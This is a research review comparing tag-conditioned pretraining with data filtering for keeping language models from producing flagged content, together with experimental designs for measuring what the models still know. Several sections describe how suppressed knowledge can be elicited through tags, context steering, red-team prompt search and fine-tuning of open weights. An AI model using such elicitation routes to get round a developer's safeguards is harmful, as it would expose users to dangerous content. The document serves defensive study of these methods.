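# What tag-conditioned language models still know about flagged content, compared with filtered models

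## How tagging and filtering treat unwanted text

Data filtering and tag-conditioned pretraining are two ways to keep a language model from producing unwanted text. Filtering removes the text from the training data. Tagging leaves it in and places a special marker beside it, so that the model learns to associate the two and tends not to produce the text when the marker is absent. Either method can give a model that avoids the subject in ordinary use, but a tagged model may still hold the knowledge in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, because it trained on all of the text.

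Researchers can estimate how much a model still knows about flagged content by prompting it, by using small classifiers to read its internal state, and by briefly training it further. No published study appears to have trained tagged and filtered models from scratch on the same facts and applied all three methods, so the comparison relies on experiments that each cover part of it.

### Pretraining and the text classifier

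Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage in making a language model. The developer starts with a neural network whose weights are random and a very large collection of documents, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next and adjusts the weights to raise that number. For a document x made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, ordinary training maximizes

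log p(x) = Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all positions t. The loss is this quantity with its sign reversed.

The formula does not distinguish facts from style, or welcome text from unwelcome text. If many documents state that an invented drug, quendrafil, treats gout, a network that stores this fact predicts those documents better, so training pushes the weights toward storing it. The unfiltered model is pretrained on the whole collection, with nothing removed or marked, and is the baseline for the comparisons that follow.

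Tagging and filtering both begin with a classifier, a program that scores text, and flag text that falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The classifier can be simple. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a neural network that estimates how toxic a comment is, a detector that counts email addresses and other personal details, and an off-the-shelf checker for the Python style guide. For general web text, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored passages from 0 to 5 with two classifiers and kept the higher score, preferring false alarms to misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, scored individual tokens and flagged medical content as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

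If the classifier misses an unwanted passage, the passage stays in the filtered model's data and goes untagged in the tagged model's data, so both models learn it as ordinary text. Even a small amount of missed text can matter. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could produce basic French when given the right prompt, because some of its English training documents happened to quote bits of French. False alarms do more harm to the filtered model, which loses the benign text entirely, while the tagged model still learns it under the wrong label.

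### The two training objectives

Filtering changes the ordinary objective in one place. In the version that Korbak and colleagues give, where a higher score means more acceptable text and t is the threshold, a document contributes

L(x) = log p(x) if its average score is above t, and 0 otherwise.

A flagged document with zero contribution doesn't change the model's weights, so in practice the developer discards it. Korbak and colleagues then trained on the remaining documents more than once, until they reached a fixed number of tokens. Their filtered models were therefore trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered ones but with more repetition of the acceptable documents, which may explain some small differences between the two.

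When a filter works on tokens, "zero loss on flagged text" can mean either loss masking or removal. With loss masking, the network still processes the flagged tokens as context for what follows but is not trained to predict them. Removal replaces them with a blank placeholder. Rathi and Radford note that masking keeps the surrounding text coherent but may let the network build useful internal representations of words it never learns to predict. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text. The claim that a filtered model "never saw" something is therefore accurate for removed tokens and discarded documents, but not for masked tokens.

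Conditional training, the usual name for pretraining with tags, keeps every document. It splits each one into segments x₁ to xₙ (sentences, or lines of code), puts a control token cᵢ before each segment according to its score, and maximizes the probability of the whole sequence:

L(x) = log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

The ordinary rules of probability split this into two sums:

L(x) = Σ log p(cᵢ | everything before) + Σ log p(xᵢ | cᵢ, everything before)

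The first sum trains the network to predict the tag from the text before it, which in effect builds a rough copy of the classifier into the model. The second sum is ordinary next-token prediction with the tag as one more token of context. It isn't reduced for flagged segments, so a sentence about quendrafil changes the weights roughly as much under a "bad" tag as it would in an unfiltered model. This is the main reason to expect latent knowledge, which is information stored in a model's weights that its default behavior doesn't show.

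Korbak and colleagues argue for keeping the text because good data is scarce, so heavy filtering reduces a model's general ability. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) also argue for keeping it in *Mark, Don't Erase*, on the grounds that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it has to refuse to give. The evidence on refusal is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models responded better to refusal training on medical questions than an unfiltered baseline did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must learn a subject before it can decline to discuss it.

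### Three ways to place a tag

Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" token before every segment, which they report worked substantially better than one token per document. To generate text, they prompt the model with the "good" token and set the probability of the "bad" token to zero, so the model cannot condition its output on that token. They also left about 1% of sentences untagged because they found that this slightly improved general ability. Their explanation is that untagged text would otherwise be unfamiliar to the model.

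Maini and colleagues insert a warning token at random positions in flagged text only. The number of warnings is 5% of the passage's length, so a flagged passage of 400 tokens carries about 20. They tried 3%, 5% and 10%, and 5% gave the lowest rate of harmful completions. The model learns to predict the warning token, and the decoding program uses that prediction when generating text. At each step, the program holds several candidate continuations, discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning token, and keeps the most probable of the rest. The training data also included rewritten versions of harmful passages and examples of refusals, so the results do not isolate the effect of the tag.

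Lee and colleagues place a token directly before each flagged sentence. They flag a sentence when its embedding, a numerical summary of its meaning, lies close enough to an axis that runs from clinical vocabulary to vocabulary about manipulating organisms. At their main setting, this flags 40.5% of the sentences in a collection of biology papers. They exclude the token's own position from the loss, which drops the first sum in the equation above, so the model reads the token but is never trained to write it. They applied this method to models that were already pretrained and instruction-tuned, then fine-tuned them to pair the condition without the token with refusals. They say they have not tested adding the token from the start of pretraining.

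Only Korbak and colleagues compare their design with a filtered model trained from scratch on the same data. Their models are small (124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens). The tests measure what the models write and how well they handle standard language tasks, but not how much flagged information stayed in the weights.

Production pretraining now also uses more ordinary tags. Rallio's *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Google's PaLM 2 used control tokens. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter model whose training examples each open with a readable label giving content type, language, domain and source. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, StepFun stopped counting the label in the loss and kept it only as context. These tags are meant to speed up training. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), Fan, Hashemi and colleagues tested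 a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that putting the web address or a fine-grained quality score before each document let it match, after 60 billion tokens, what ordinary training reached after 100 billion. Coarse labels brought no noticeable gain. A two-valued good/bad tag is about as coarse as possible, so developers probably shouldn't count on it to speed up training.

### What the model does when no tag is present

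In normal use nobody types a tag. Korbak and colleagues settle the matter by supplying the "good" token themselves. A developer who relies on the mere absence of a warning has to ask what the model assumes in its place. The rule of total probability gives a first answer:

p(text | context) = Σ p(text | context, tag) × p(tag | context)

with the sum running over the possible tags. The prediction is a weighted average of what the model would write under each tag, and the weights depend on how well each tag fits the context so far. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. Given no label, the model has to infer the source from the prompt, and a few sentences in the style of Reddit can tip it into writing like Reddit. Whoever writes the context controls the inference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning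 (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) uses the same decomposition for artificial languages, with a hidden grammar in the place of the hidden source.

Take two tags, "flagged" and "unflagged", and the question of what quendrafil treats. Suppose there are twenty plausible conditions, so that a guess is right 5% of the time. Suppose also that the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.80 under the flagged tag and 0.05, the level of a guess, under the unflagged tag. The classifier flagged 2% of the training text. With a neutral prompt and no tag, the probability of the correct answer is

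0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.065

which is hard to tell from guessing. Now put a sentence in the style of a medical textbook before the question, and say that such a sentence is ten times as common in flagged text as in unflagged text. The odds of the flagged tag rise from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 0.17. A second, independent sentence of the same kind takes the odds to 200:98, or 0.67.

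| Prompt | Probability of the flagged tag | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged tag supplied | 0 | 0.05 |
| No tag, neutral context | 0.02 | 0.065 |
| No tag, one textbook sentence | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| No tag, two textbook sentences | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Flagged tag supplied | 1 | 0.80 |

The weights are the same in every row. A filtered model has no flagged branch to include in the average, and in this example its answer stays near 0.05 for every prompt.

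The equation describes the training data exactly, but a real model only approximates it, and can do so for untagged text only if its training included some. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences untagged, which helps with this, and Fan and colleagues drop the label from 10% of their documents. If only flagged text carries a mark, 400 tokens without one make the flagged condition less likely, however medical they sound. The first row of the table is also less safe than it looks, because almost no training text pairs a medical question with an "unflagged" tag, so the model must extrapolate. Setting the probability of the "bad" token to zero stops the model from writing the tag, but the context can still be evidence for it.

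There is some evidence that behavior trained under a tag can appear without it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a quarantine token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that misbehavior belongs in the quarantine context. They then trained it on harmful advice with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, the model misbehaved less than an untreated one, but prompts close in meaning to the training prompts brought back some of the misbehavior. The mixture equation predicts this pattern, though a simpler explanation is that part of the behavior may never have become attached to the token. The experiment tested a tendency to give bad advice, not factual knowledge. Castillo and colleagues respond to the same weakness with an architecture in which control signals enter through a separate channel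 that the decoder can read but the text cannot alter.

### Three meanings of "knows"

Whether a tagged model "knows" what quendrafil treats depends on which of these is meant:

- The model gives the answer by default, with no tag calling for flagged content.
- Someone can bring the model to give the answer. The general term is elicitation, and it covers supplying the tag, few-shot prompting (placing a few solved examples before the question) and brief fine-tuning.
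- The model's activations or weights encode the answer, whether or not anyone has found a way to make the model produce it. Researchers look for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations.

The tagged model in the table fails by default but succeeds under elicitation. The filtered model should fail in both cases, provided the classifier missed little of the unwanted text.

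Each test can mislead. If prompting fails to elicit a fact, the prompts may just have been poor. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses in its output. Fine-tuning can teach the model a fact instead of revealing that it already knew it, so a sound test keeps some flagged facts out of the fine-tuning data and scores the model only on those.

Which meaning matters depends on how people will reach the model. If they use it through an interface, the developer decides whether a tag can enter the prompt and whether customers may fine-tune. Lee and colleagues assume this setting, in which the developer controls the serving software and the tokenizer, and an attacker sees only output tokens and their scores. The developer can also add classifiers that screen requests and answers, although Rathi and Radford point out that attacks that take few resources have got past those too.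 In this setting, the model's default behavior and what prompts alone can elicit matter most. Knowledge that no prompt can elicit does little harm, at least until the developer starts to sell fine-tuning.

Once the weights are public, the developer can't stop anyone who downloads the model from supplying the tag, lifting a block on a token or training the model further. Lee and colleagues exclude attackers who have the weights from their threat model, and they write that an open release would need additional defenses acting on the weights themselves. For such a release, a low score on default behavior is weak reassurance, and the developer needs to know what the weights encode and how much further training would bring it out.

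## Training comparable models and choosing the test questions

A fair comparison of tagging and filtering needs models that differ only in what the developer did with the flagged text. It also needs questions that a model can answer only if it learned from that text. A mistake in setting up the models or choosing the questions can look like a difference in knowledge.

### Four models from one corpus

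The experimenter runs the classifier once, stores the list of flagged segments, and uses it to build four training sets from the same corpus.

| Model | Flagged text | What its score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Kept, no tags | How much the corpus teaches when nobody intervenes |
| Filtered | Removed and replaced | What a model can get from the remaining text and from guessing |
| Tagged | Kept, with a tag on every flagged segment | What the tag hides by default and what the model still knows |
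| Random-tag | Kept, with the same number of tags on segments chosen by lot | What tags do to a model whatever they mark |

The scores of the unfiltered and filtered models set the top and bottom of the scale for judging the tagged model. If the unfiltered model scores near chance, the test can't show differences between the models, and this is a real risk with small models. Rathi and Radford got no usable signal from multiple-choice questions with models smaller than their largest, which had 1.8 billion parameters. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used models of 113 million to 1 billion parameters and measured the probability of the correct answer text, which can change even while accuracy stays at chance.

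All four models should have the same architecture, starting weights, document order and token budget. The budget should count only text, not tags. If a tag precedes every 25-token sentence, tags make up about 4% of the sequence, so a budget that includes them gives a tagged model about 4% less text. The filter and the tags should also apply to the same unit of text. If the filter drops whole documents while the tags mark single sentences, the filtered model also loses the harmless sentences around the flagged ones.

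### Why one model gets random tags

Fine-tuning can make a behavior depend on an arbitrary pattern in the training data. When every training prompt contains the same irrelevant sentence, the model often shows the trained behavior less once that sentence is removed, although in some setups removing it makes no difference or even increases the behavior.

If a tagged model fails a question about what quendrafil treats when the prompt has no tag, there are two possible explanations. It may have linked medical facts to the tag, as the developer intended, or it may do worse on any prompt that lacks the tokens it saw in training. The random-tag model faces the same change of format, but its tags have no link to medicine. If both models score equally low on flagged questions without a tag, tagging the medical text specifically had no effect. If only the tagged model scores low, the change of format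 isn't the cause.

The experimenter should draw a new random tag for every segment. If each website or drug kept one random tag, the tag would group related text, and the model could learn from that grouping. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses before documents and found that replacing each address with a meaningless string of characters left the average score at 56.7. The model could still use the strings to tell which documents belonged together.

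*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* found that models trained with metadata did worse on short prompts because they had become worse at inferring the hidden source from little context. They caught up when the prompts were longer. The random-tag model probably wouldn't show this weakness, since a model has no reason to rely on tags that carry no information, so comparing against it may not rule the weakness out. Longer test prompts and questions from a harmless subject are more likely to expose it.

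### Replacing the removed text

Filtering makes the training set smaller. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without biology text related to dangerous pathogens. Their word-list filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. If those documents were of average length, a stage of 500 billion tokens would lose about 42 billion.

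The researchers trained every model on a total of 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models made slightly more than one pass over the remaining data. For one filtered model, they also replaced documents in the final 50-billion-token stage to keep the share of scientific text about the same. The replacements contained terms from the word list, but a second, more careful classifier had approved them.

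Repeating the remaining data tends to make filtering look more effective than it is. The filtered model is trained on less scientific text, so it may fail a question because it handles scientific prose poorly, even if the question needs no flagged fact. Repetition itself can also hurt performance. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which performance dropped significantly once repeated text made up more than 3% of the corpus. Repeating some documents once is probably less harmful than repeating a few many times.

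Substitution has the opposite bias. The approved documents are closest to the classifier's threshold, so they are the most likely to contain flagged facts that the classifier missed. They also give the filtered model related material that may not be in the other models' data.

In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the choice made no clear difference. The model with the word-list filter throughout scored 34.68% on multiple-choice questions and 24.44% on a harder format, against 33.87% and 26.77% for the model with substitutes. The differences are in opposite directions and within sampling error. The two filters also removed different amounts of text in the final stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacement. An experimenter who has the resources should train a small filtered model each way and check that the conclusions agree.

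### Questions that only flagged documents can answer

Because both models learn whatever flagged text the classifier misses, they can look more alike than the methods really are. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the flagged documents in a test set, which sounds safe but isn't for facts that many documents repeat. If k documents state a fact and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

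1 − 0.98ᵏ

The chance that at least one document about a fact gets past the classifier is 28% with 16 documents and 73% with 64. With 256 documents, about five get through on average. Real misses probably cluster in text unlike the classifier's training examples, so many documents will get through for some facts and none for others.

Rathi and Radford simulated worse classifiers by flipping labels at random. Even a small rise in a good classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective, though further errors mattered less once the classifier was poor. A stricter threshold recovered much of the lost effectiveness but removed more harmless text.

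To find questions that depend on flagged text, the experimenter can write questions from flagged documents, then search the retained text and discard any question whose subject and answer appear in the same document. This search won't catch questions whose answers a model can infer. For example, a model that has never read about a particular statin may still infer from the ending of its name that it lowers cholesterol.

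Asking each question with and without its source passage also helps. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and told it to make them hard to answer without the abstract and trivial with it. If the unfiltered model fails a question even when given the passage, the question may be badly written or too hard to measure recall.

Keeping only the questions that the filtered model gets wrong guarantees it a low score, partly by selecting its unlucky guesses. An experimenter who wants to select questions this way should use a separate filtered model, trained from different starting weights, to choose them.

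### Planted facts

Invented facts avoid most of these problems. If the claim that quendrafil treats gout appears only in planted documents, a model that gives this answer either learned it from them or guessed, and the experimenter knows how often a guess would be right.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) uses 400 invented people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. The four statements about each person appear in all 24 possible orders, which makes 9,600 texts. At test time the model reads three of the statements and completes the fourth. The prompt repeats the training text almost word for word, so the task is close to recitation.

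A test of knowledge should vary the wording. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) makes this point about its invented biographies, which have six attributes, none of which can be derived from another. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses realistic documents in several styles about made-up events. Training on structured lists of the facts improved question answering least, and models remembered more from the varied documents.

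Wei and colleagues planted invented biographies in the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They first removed 7,540 documents that matched the material they were inserting, then randomly chose how many times each text appeared, from 0 to 256. The texts with zero copies give the guessing rate, and the others show how much repetition a model needs to learn a text. How well a model memorized a text depended on how often the text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. Models could forget text that stopped appearing, so the planted documents should be spread evenly over training. Many of the invented people had names chosen to suit their nationality, which a new experiment should avoid because a model could guess the nationality from the name.

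For the four-model comparison, the experimenter could invent a few thousand drugs and divide them at random into three groups:

- **Flagged:** documents about these drugs carry the flagged label, so the filter removes them and the tagged model sees them with a tag.
- **Acceptable:** documents about these drugs stay in every training set as ordinary text.
- **Absent:** no document mentions these drugs.

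All four models should learn the acceptable drugs about equally well and score at chance on the absent ones. If they don't, something other than the treatment of flagged text differs between them. The experimenter knows where every copy is, so they can also leave a chosen share of the flagged copies unlabeled and directly measure the effect of classifier misses.

Planting also makes replacement much less of a problem if the filter removes only the planted documents. Wei and colleagues inserted 79.9 million tokens in total, or 0.08% of their smaller corpus, so whatever replaces that text can hardly affect general ability.

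A test on a real subject is still necessary because planted facts stand alone. In real medicine, facts support one another, and a model that has lost some may reconstruct them from the rest. Planted facts also don't show what happens to tendencies, such as a habit of giving reckless advice.

### A nearby harmless subject

Filtering out one subject also hurts a model's performance on neighboring subjects. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents from the training data of their 1-billion-parameter model, its loss on the correct answers rose by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology questions, and 0.03 for general questions. Such a model may therefore do worse on medical questions partly because it knows less biology.

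The experimenter should therefore test all four models on a nearby subject that nobody wants to suppress. If the filtered model's score drops on that subject, the filter removed too much. If the tagged model's score drops without the tag in the prompt but recovers with it, the model is treating harmless material as if it were flagged.

*RippleBench* (2025) allows a finer check of how far a drop in accuracy extends from the flagged subject. It starts from 584 topics in WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that researchers use as a harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge. It retrieves 1,000 related Wikipedia topics for each and supplies 352,961 questions ordered by distance from the starting topics. The experimenter should shuffle the answer options first, because the correct one is B or C in 82% of the questions.

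### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. They then showed three other language models the options without the questions, and the models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%. At least one of these models probably had not memorized the answers, since its reported training data ended before the test came out.

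All three models answered 405 questions correctly. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues dropped these 405 questions and called the other 868 the robust subset.

They also built a cloze version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The evaluation program computes the probability of each answer as a continuation of the question, corrects for the answer's length, and takes the most probable as the model's choice. This doesn't work for questions with options such as "both A and C", so they removed 197 questions and kept 1,076.

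| Questions | Number | Unfiltered model | Filtered model (word list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% |
| Shortcut | 405 | 73.33% | 49.14% |
| Robust | 868 | 43.20% | 34.68% |
| Cloze | 1,076 | 36.34% | 24.44% |

Dropping the shortcut questions lowers both models' scores but barely changes how they compare. The filtered model's margin over chance is 54% of the unfiltered model's on the full test (14.9 points versus 27.8) and 53% on the robust subset. On the cloze questions, the filtered model scores no better than chance.

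This may be because the filtered model lacks the facts but knows enough general biology to rule out bad options when it sees them together, or because the cloze format is too hard for weak knowledge to show up in the scores. The second explanation has some support, because the cloze format also lowers the scores of models that clearly know the subject. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger model from Meta, scores 72.43% on the full test but 46.28% on the cloze version. A comparison of tagged and filtered models should report results for both formats.

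A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed many of the documents that teach a model to answer exam-style questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training their unfiltered model and one filtered model on 98,764 harmless multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

With planted facts, the experimenter can remove most shortcuts in advance. If every wrong option is the right answer for some other invented drug, and each condition is the right answer equally often, a model cannot use the options alone to do better than chance.

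### Sampling error

The 405 shortcut questions and 868 robust ones total 1,273, which matches the count for WMDP-Bio in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the test, reports 4,157 questions for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry combined.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions its makers could have asked. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

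SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 50% on 1,273 questions, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 2.7 points.

For the difference between two models with equal standard errors, the formula becomes

SE(difference) = SE × √(2 − 2r)

where r is the correlation between their scores on the same questions. If r = 0, the standard error is about 2.0 points. If r = 0.5, it is 1.4, the same as for one model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this last value is a good rule of thumb for many tests.

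The smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. This multiplier allows a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference that large. The table is calculated for scores near 50%, where the standard error is largest.

| Test | Questions | Detectable difference, r = 0.5 | Detectable difference, r = 0 |
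|---|---|---|---|
| Full WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 3.9 points | 5.6 points |
| Cloze subset | 1,076 | 4.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Robust subset | 868 | 4.8 points | 6.7 points |

The last column is safer to use when one of the models is close to guessing, because lucky guesses don't correlate with anything. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered and unfiltered models differ by 8.5 to 12.9 points on these three sets, which is large enough either way.

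The test may not detect the difference between a tagged and an unfiltered model. If a tagged model, prompted with its tag, kept 90% of the unfiltered model's 27.8-point margin over chance, it would score 2.8 points lower, and the full test would probably miss that difference. Even with r = 0.5, the full test can reliably detect only losses of at least about 14% of the margin, and the robust subset only losses of at least about 26%.

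One way to gain precision is to score the probability the model assigns to the right option instead of marking its answer right or wrong. In an example from Miller, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and r is 0.5. The variance of the difference is then 1/12 per question (he prints 1/9, but his formula gives 1/12), and the smallest detectable difference on the full test falls to 2.3 points.

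Planted facts allow a larger test. Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points takes about 4,900 independent questions, assuming right-or-wrong scoring and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores. Several questions about the same invented drug aren't independent, since a model that missed the documents will fail them all. On one reading test, Miller's correction for such groups tripled the standard error. Inventing more drugs is therefore better than asking more questions about each one.

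These formulas don't account for random variation between training runs. Two models trained on the same data from different starting weights will differ somewhat, and adding more questions can't remove that difference, so the experimenter has to train each of the four models more than once. Few groups could pay for this at the scale of *Deep Ignorance*, where one model took about five days on 128 high-end processors. Models of around a billion parameters are a more realistic choice.

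## Measuring what the model says by default

Default behavior is easy to measure because the experimenter only has to generate text and score it. Most of the published evidence on tagged models concerns this behavior.

### Sampling with and without the approved tag

All four models get the same prompts and sampling settings. The tagged and random-tag models get the prompts twice, first with no tag and then with the approved tag, such as the "good" token that Korbak and colleagues use.

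The two runs can differ greatly. The mixture equation implies that an ideal tagged model, given an empty prompt and no tag, writes flagged content as often as its training text contains it, just as an ideal unfiltered model does. Tags sort the training text into two groups without changing how common each group is, so any reduction in flagged content has to come from supplying the approved tag or steering the model away from the other one.

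A developer can also prepare a model for untagged use during training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes a final stage that leaves web addresses out of the training documents so that the model works normally without them. Doing the same with safety tags would be risky, because the model would learn to write flagged text by default if the final stage included such text untagged. When tagging starts may also matter. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that models were easier to steer toward safe text when the interventions began at the start of pretraining.

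An empty prompt gives an overall rate, but users rarely send one. The experimenter should add:

- neutral prompts on unrelated subjects
- prompts that invite flagged content, such as the unfinished sentence "Doctors prescribe quendrafil for"
- harmless prompts that resemble the inviting ones, such as a question about a fictional doctor's career

The last group shows whether a model avoids only flagged content or anything that sounds medical. Maini and colleagues ran a similar check with 300 harmless requests on sensitive-sounding topics. A language model sorted the replies into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals.

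### Scoring the outputs

Each output needs two scores, one for whether it contains flagged content and one for whether it states the right fact. If a model writes that quendrafil treats asthma, a medical classifier will flag the sentence even though the drug actually treats gout. The first score measures what the developer wants to prevent, and only the second is evidence of what the model knows.

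The classifier that scores the outputs shouldn't be the one that chose which text to flag. Suppose that classifier detects textbook prose but misses medical slang, and slang makes up a tenth of the text that should be flagged. An unfiltered model writes such content in 5% of its samples, 4.5% in textbook prose and 0.5% in slang. A filtered model writes only the slang. The original classifier measures 4.5% for the unfiltered model and 0% for the filtered one, so the filter looks perfect, while a classifier that detects both kinds measures 5% and 0.5%. Tagging also looks more effective than it is, because the slang carries no tag.

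*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) avoids part of this problem by using one toxicity classifier to filter outputs and another to evaluate them. However, the evaluation classifier also selected the training text for the filtered models. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses the same classifier for filtering and evaluation, and describes this as the best case for the defender.

Language models used as judges need to be checked against people. Castillo and colleagues had three annotators rate from 0 to 2 how clearly a chosen concept appeared in 150 outputs. The annotators' ratings matched the judge's 60% of the time and one another's 54% of the time, so the judge was about as reliable as a person. Still, a difference of a few hundredths between two models' scores would mean little. Planted facts are easier to score because an answer key lists the right condition for each drug.

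An average score can hide rare failures. A mean toxicity of 0.01 could come from one sample in a hundred scoring 1 and the rest scoring 0, or from every sample scoring 0.01. Researchers therefore also report the expected maximum, the highest score to expect among 25 samples. If 1% of samples contain flagged content, a set of 25 has a 22% chance of including at least one of them.

A model that produces no flagged content in a test may still produce it at a low rate. If n independent samples are all clean, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For the 4,096 samples that Korbak and colleagues drew from each model, that limit is 0.07%, or about 730 outputs per million.

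### Toxic text, personal details and code style

Korbak and colleagues published the closest comparison of tagging and filtering in 2023. They pretrained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens for three tasks: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal details such as email addresses, and following the Python style guide. The first two tasks used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection, and the third used 1.5 million Python files. For each task, they trained an unfiltered model, a filtered model, a tagged model, and models with three other objectives.

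The models generated passages of 10 to 128 tokens from an empty prompt, except that the tagged model first received the "good" token. The classifier that had scored the training text then scored these passages.

Mean toxicity was 0.0141 for the unfiltered model and 0.0011 for the tagged model, about thirteen times lower. The filtered model's scores appear only in a plot, without exact values. According to the paper, filtering ranked first or second on every task, doing better than tagging on code style but worse on toxicity and personal details. The tagged and filtered models were both still improving when training ended.

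The two methods affected general ability differently. The researchers measured this ability partly by how closely each model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model (or, for code, a related programming model). By this measure, filtering reduced ability more than any other method in the experiments on personal details and code style. On a test of writing working Python programs, though, filtering was the only method to match the unfiltered model when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

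The tagged and filtered models are less closely matched than the four-model design requires. Tagging used a toxicity cutoff of 0.00056 on individual sentences, while filtering used an average cutoff of 0.00078 on whole documents, so the two methods flagged different text. The researchers also chose these cutoffs partly based on the scores of the models' samples, which favors both methods over the unfiltered baseline.

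Korbak and colleagues report no scores for the tagged model without a tag, and those scores would probably have been much worse. In an online discussion of the paper, they said they used the "good" tag for only about the safest 5% of sentences and the "bad" tag for the other 95%. With no tag and an empty prompt, the model should therefore write mostly as it does under the "bad" tag, with a toxicity close to the unfiltered model's 0.0141. The published toxicity of 0.0011 applies when a developer always supplies the "good" tag.

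Late tagging worked less well. The researchers took unfiltered models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and used tags for the rest. On personal details, the score was 0.0013 detected items per character with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags in the last half and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth. (The paper gives the length of that last run as 3.3 billion tokens, apparently a slip for 330 million.)

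### Prompts chosen to draw out flagged content

Korbak and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make each model misbehave. They began with a pool of prompts, had the model write 512 replies to each, and recorded each prompt's average score. They then picked four prompts, favoring those with high scores, and gave them to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, as examples for writing 20 more. They repeated this for ten rounds and ran the whole search ten times for each model and task.

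Filtering and tagging were generally the most robust methods, although a method that directly penalizes flagged text did better on toxicity. After ten rounds of the search, the tagged model's average scores on toxicity and personal details were still up to ten times lower than the unfiltered model's. But every method's scores rose with each round and did not clearly level off, so the result depends on when the search stops.

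Some individual prompts also score worse than the averages. On toxicity, the worst prompt in the paper's examples scored 0.96 for the unfiltered model and 0.16 for the tagged one. On personal details, the tagged model had the higher worst score, at 0.058, or about one detected item every 17 characters, compared with 0.036 for the unfiltered model.

The tagged model's prompt was a list of email addresses with placeholder names, which a model can continue by copying the pattern. The detector would count the new addresses as personal details even if they belonged to no one. A model can therefore score high on a prompt that invites flagged content through imitation alone, so a test of factual knowledge has to check the answers against facts that don't appear in the prompt.

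### Fine-tuning on ordinary language tasks

To test what the models had learned separately from what they wrote, Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned all but the code models on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language tests that includes judging grammar, detecting sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they replaced the part of the network that predicts tokens with a new output layer and trained for up to six passes over the task's data. They repeated each run three times.

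| Average GLUE score | Unfiltered | Tagged | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained for the toxicity task | 72.1 | 71.4 | 71.0 |
| Models trained for the personal-details task | 72.1 | 72.5 | 71.4 |

The same network with random starting weights scored 53.4, so pretraining added 18.7 points for the unfiltered toxicity model, 18.0 for the tagged one and 17.6 for the filtered one. Most of the differences between the models are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The clearest exception is the grammar task in the toxicity experiment, where the filtered model scored 29.9, compared with 33.4 for the tagged model and 33.8 for the unfiltered one.

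Korbak and colleagues take the GLUE results as evidence that tagging separates what a model learns from what it writes. They argue that the tagged model still learns from undesirable text because it has to predict that text. The training objective supports this argument, but the GLUE scores add little support, because the filtered model did almost as well after seeing much less undesirable text. The scores show that the tagged models kept useful general representations of language, but none of the eight tasks requires anything found only in flagged text.

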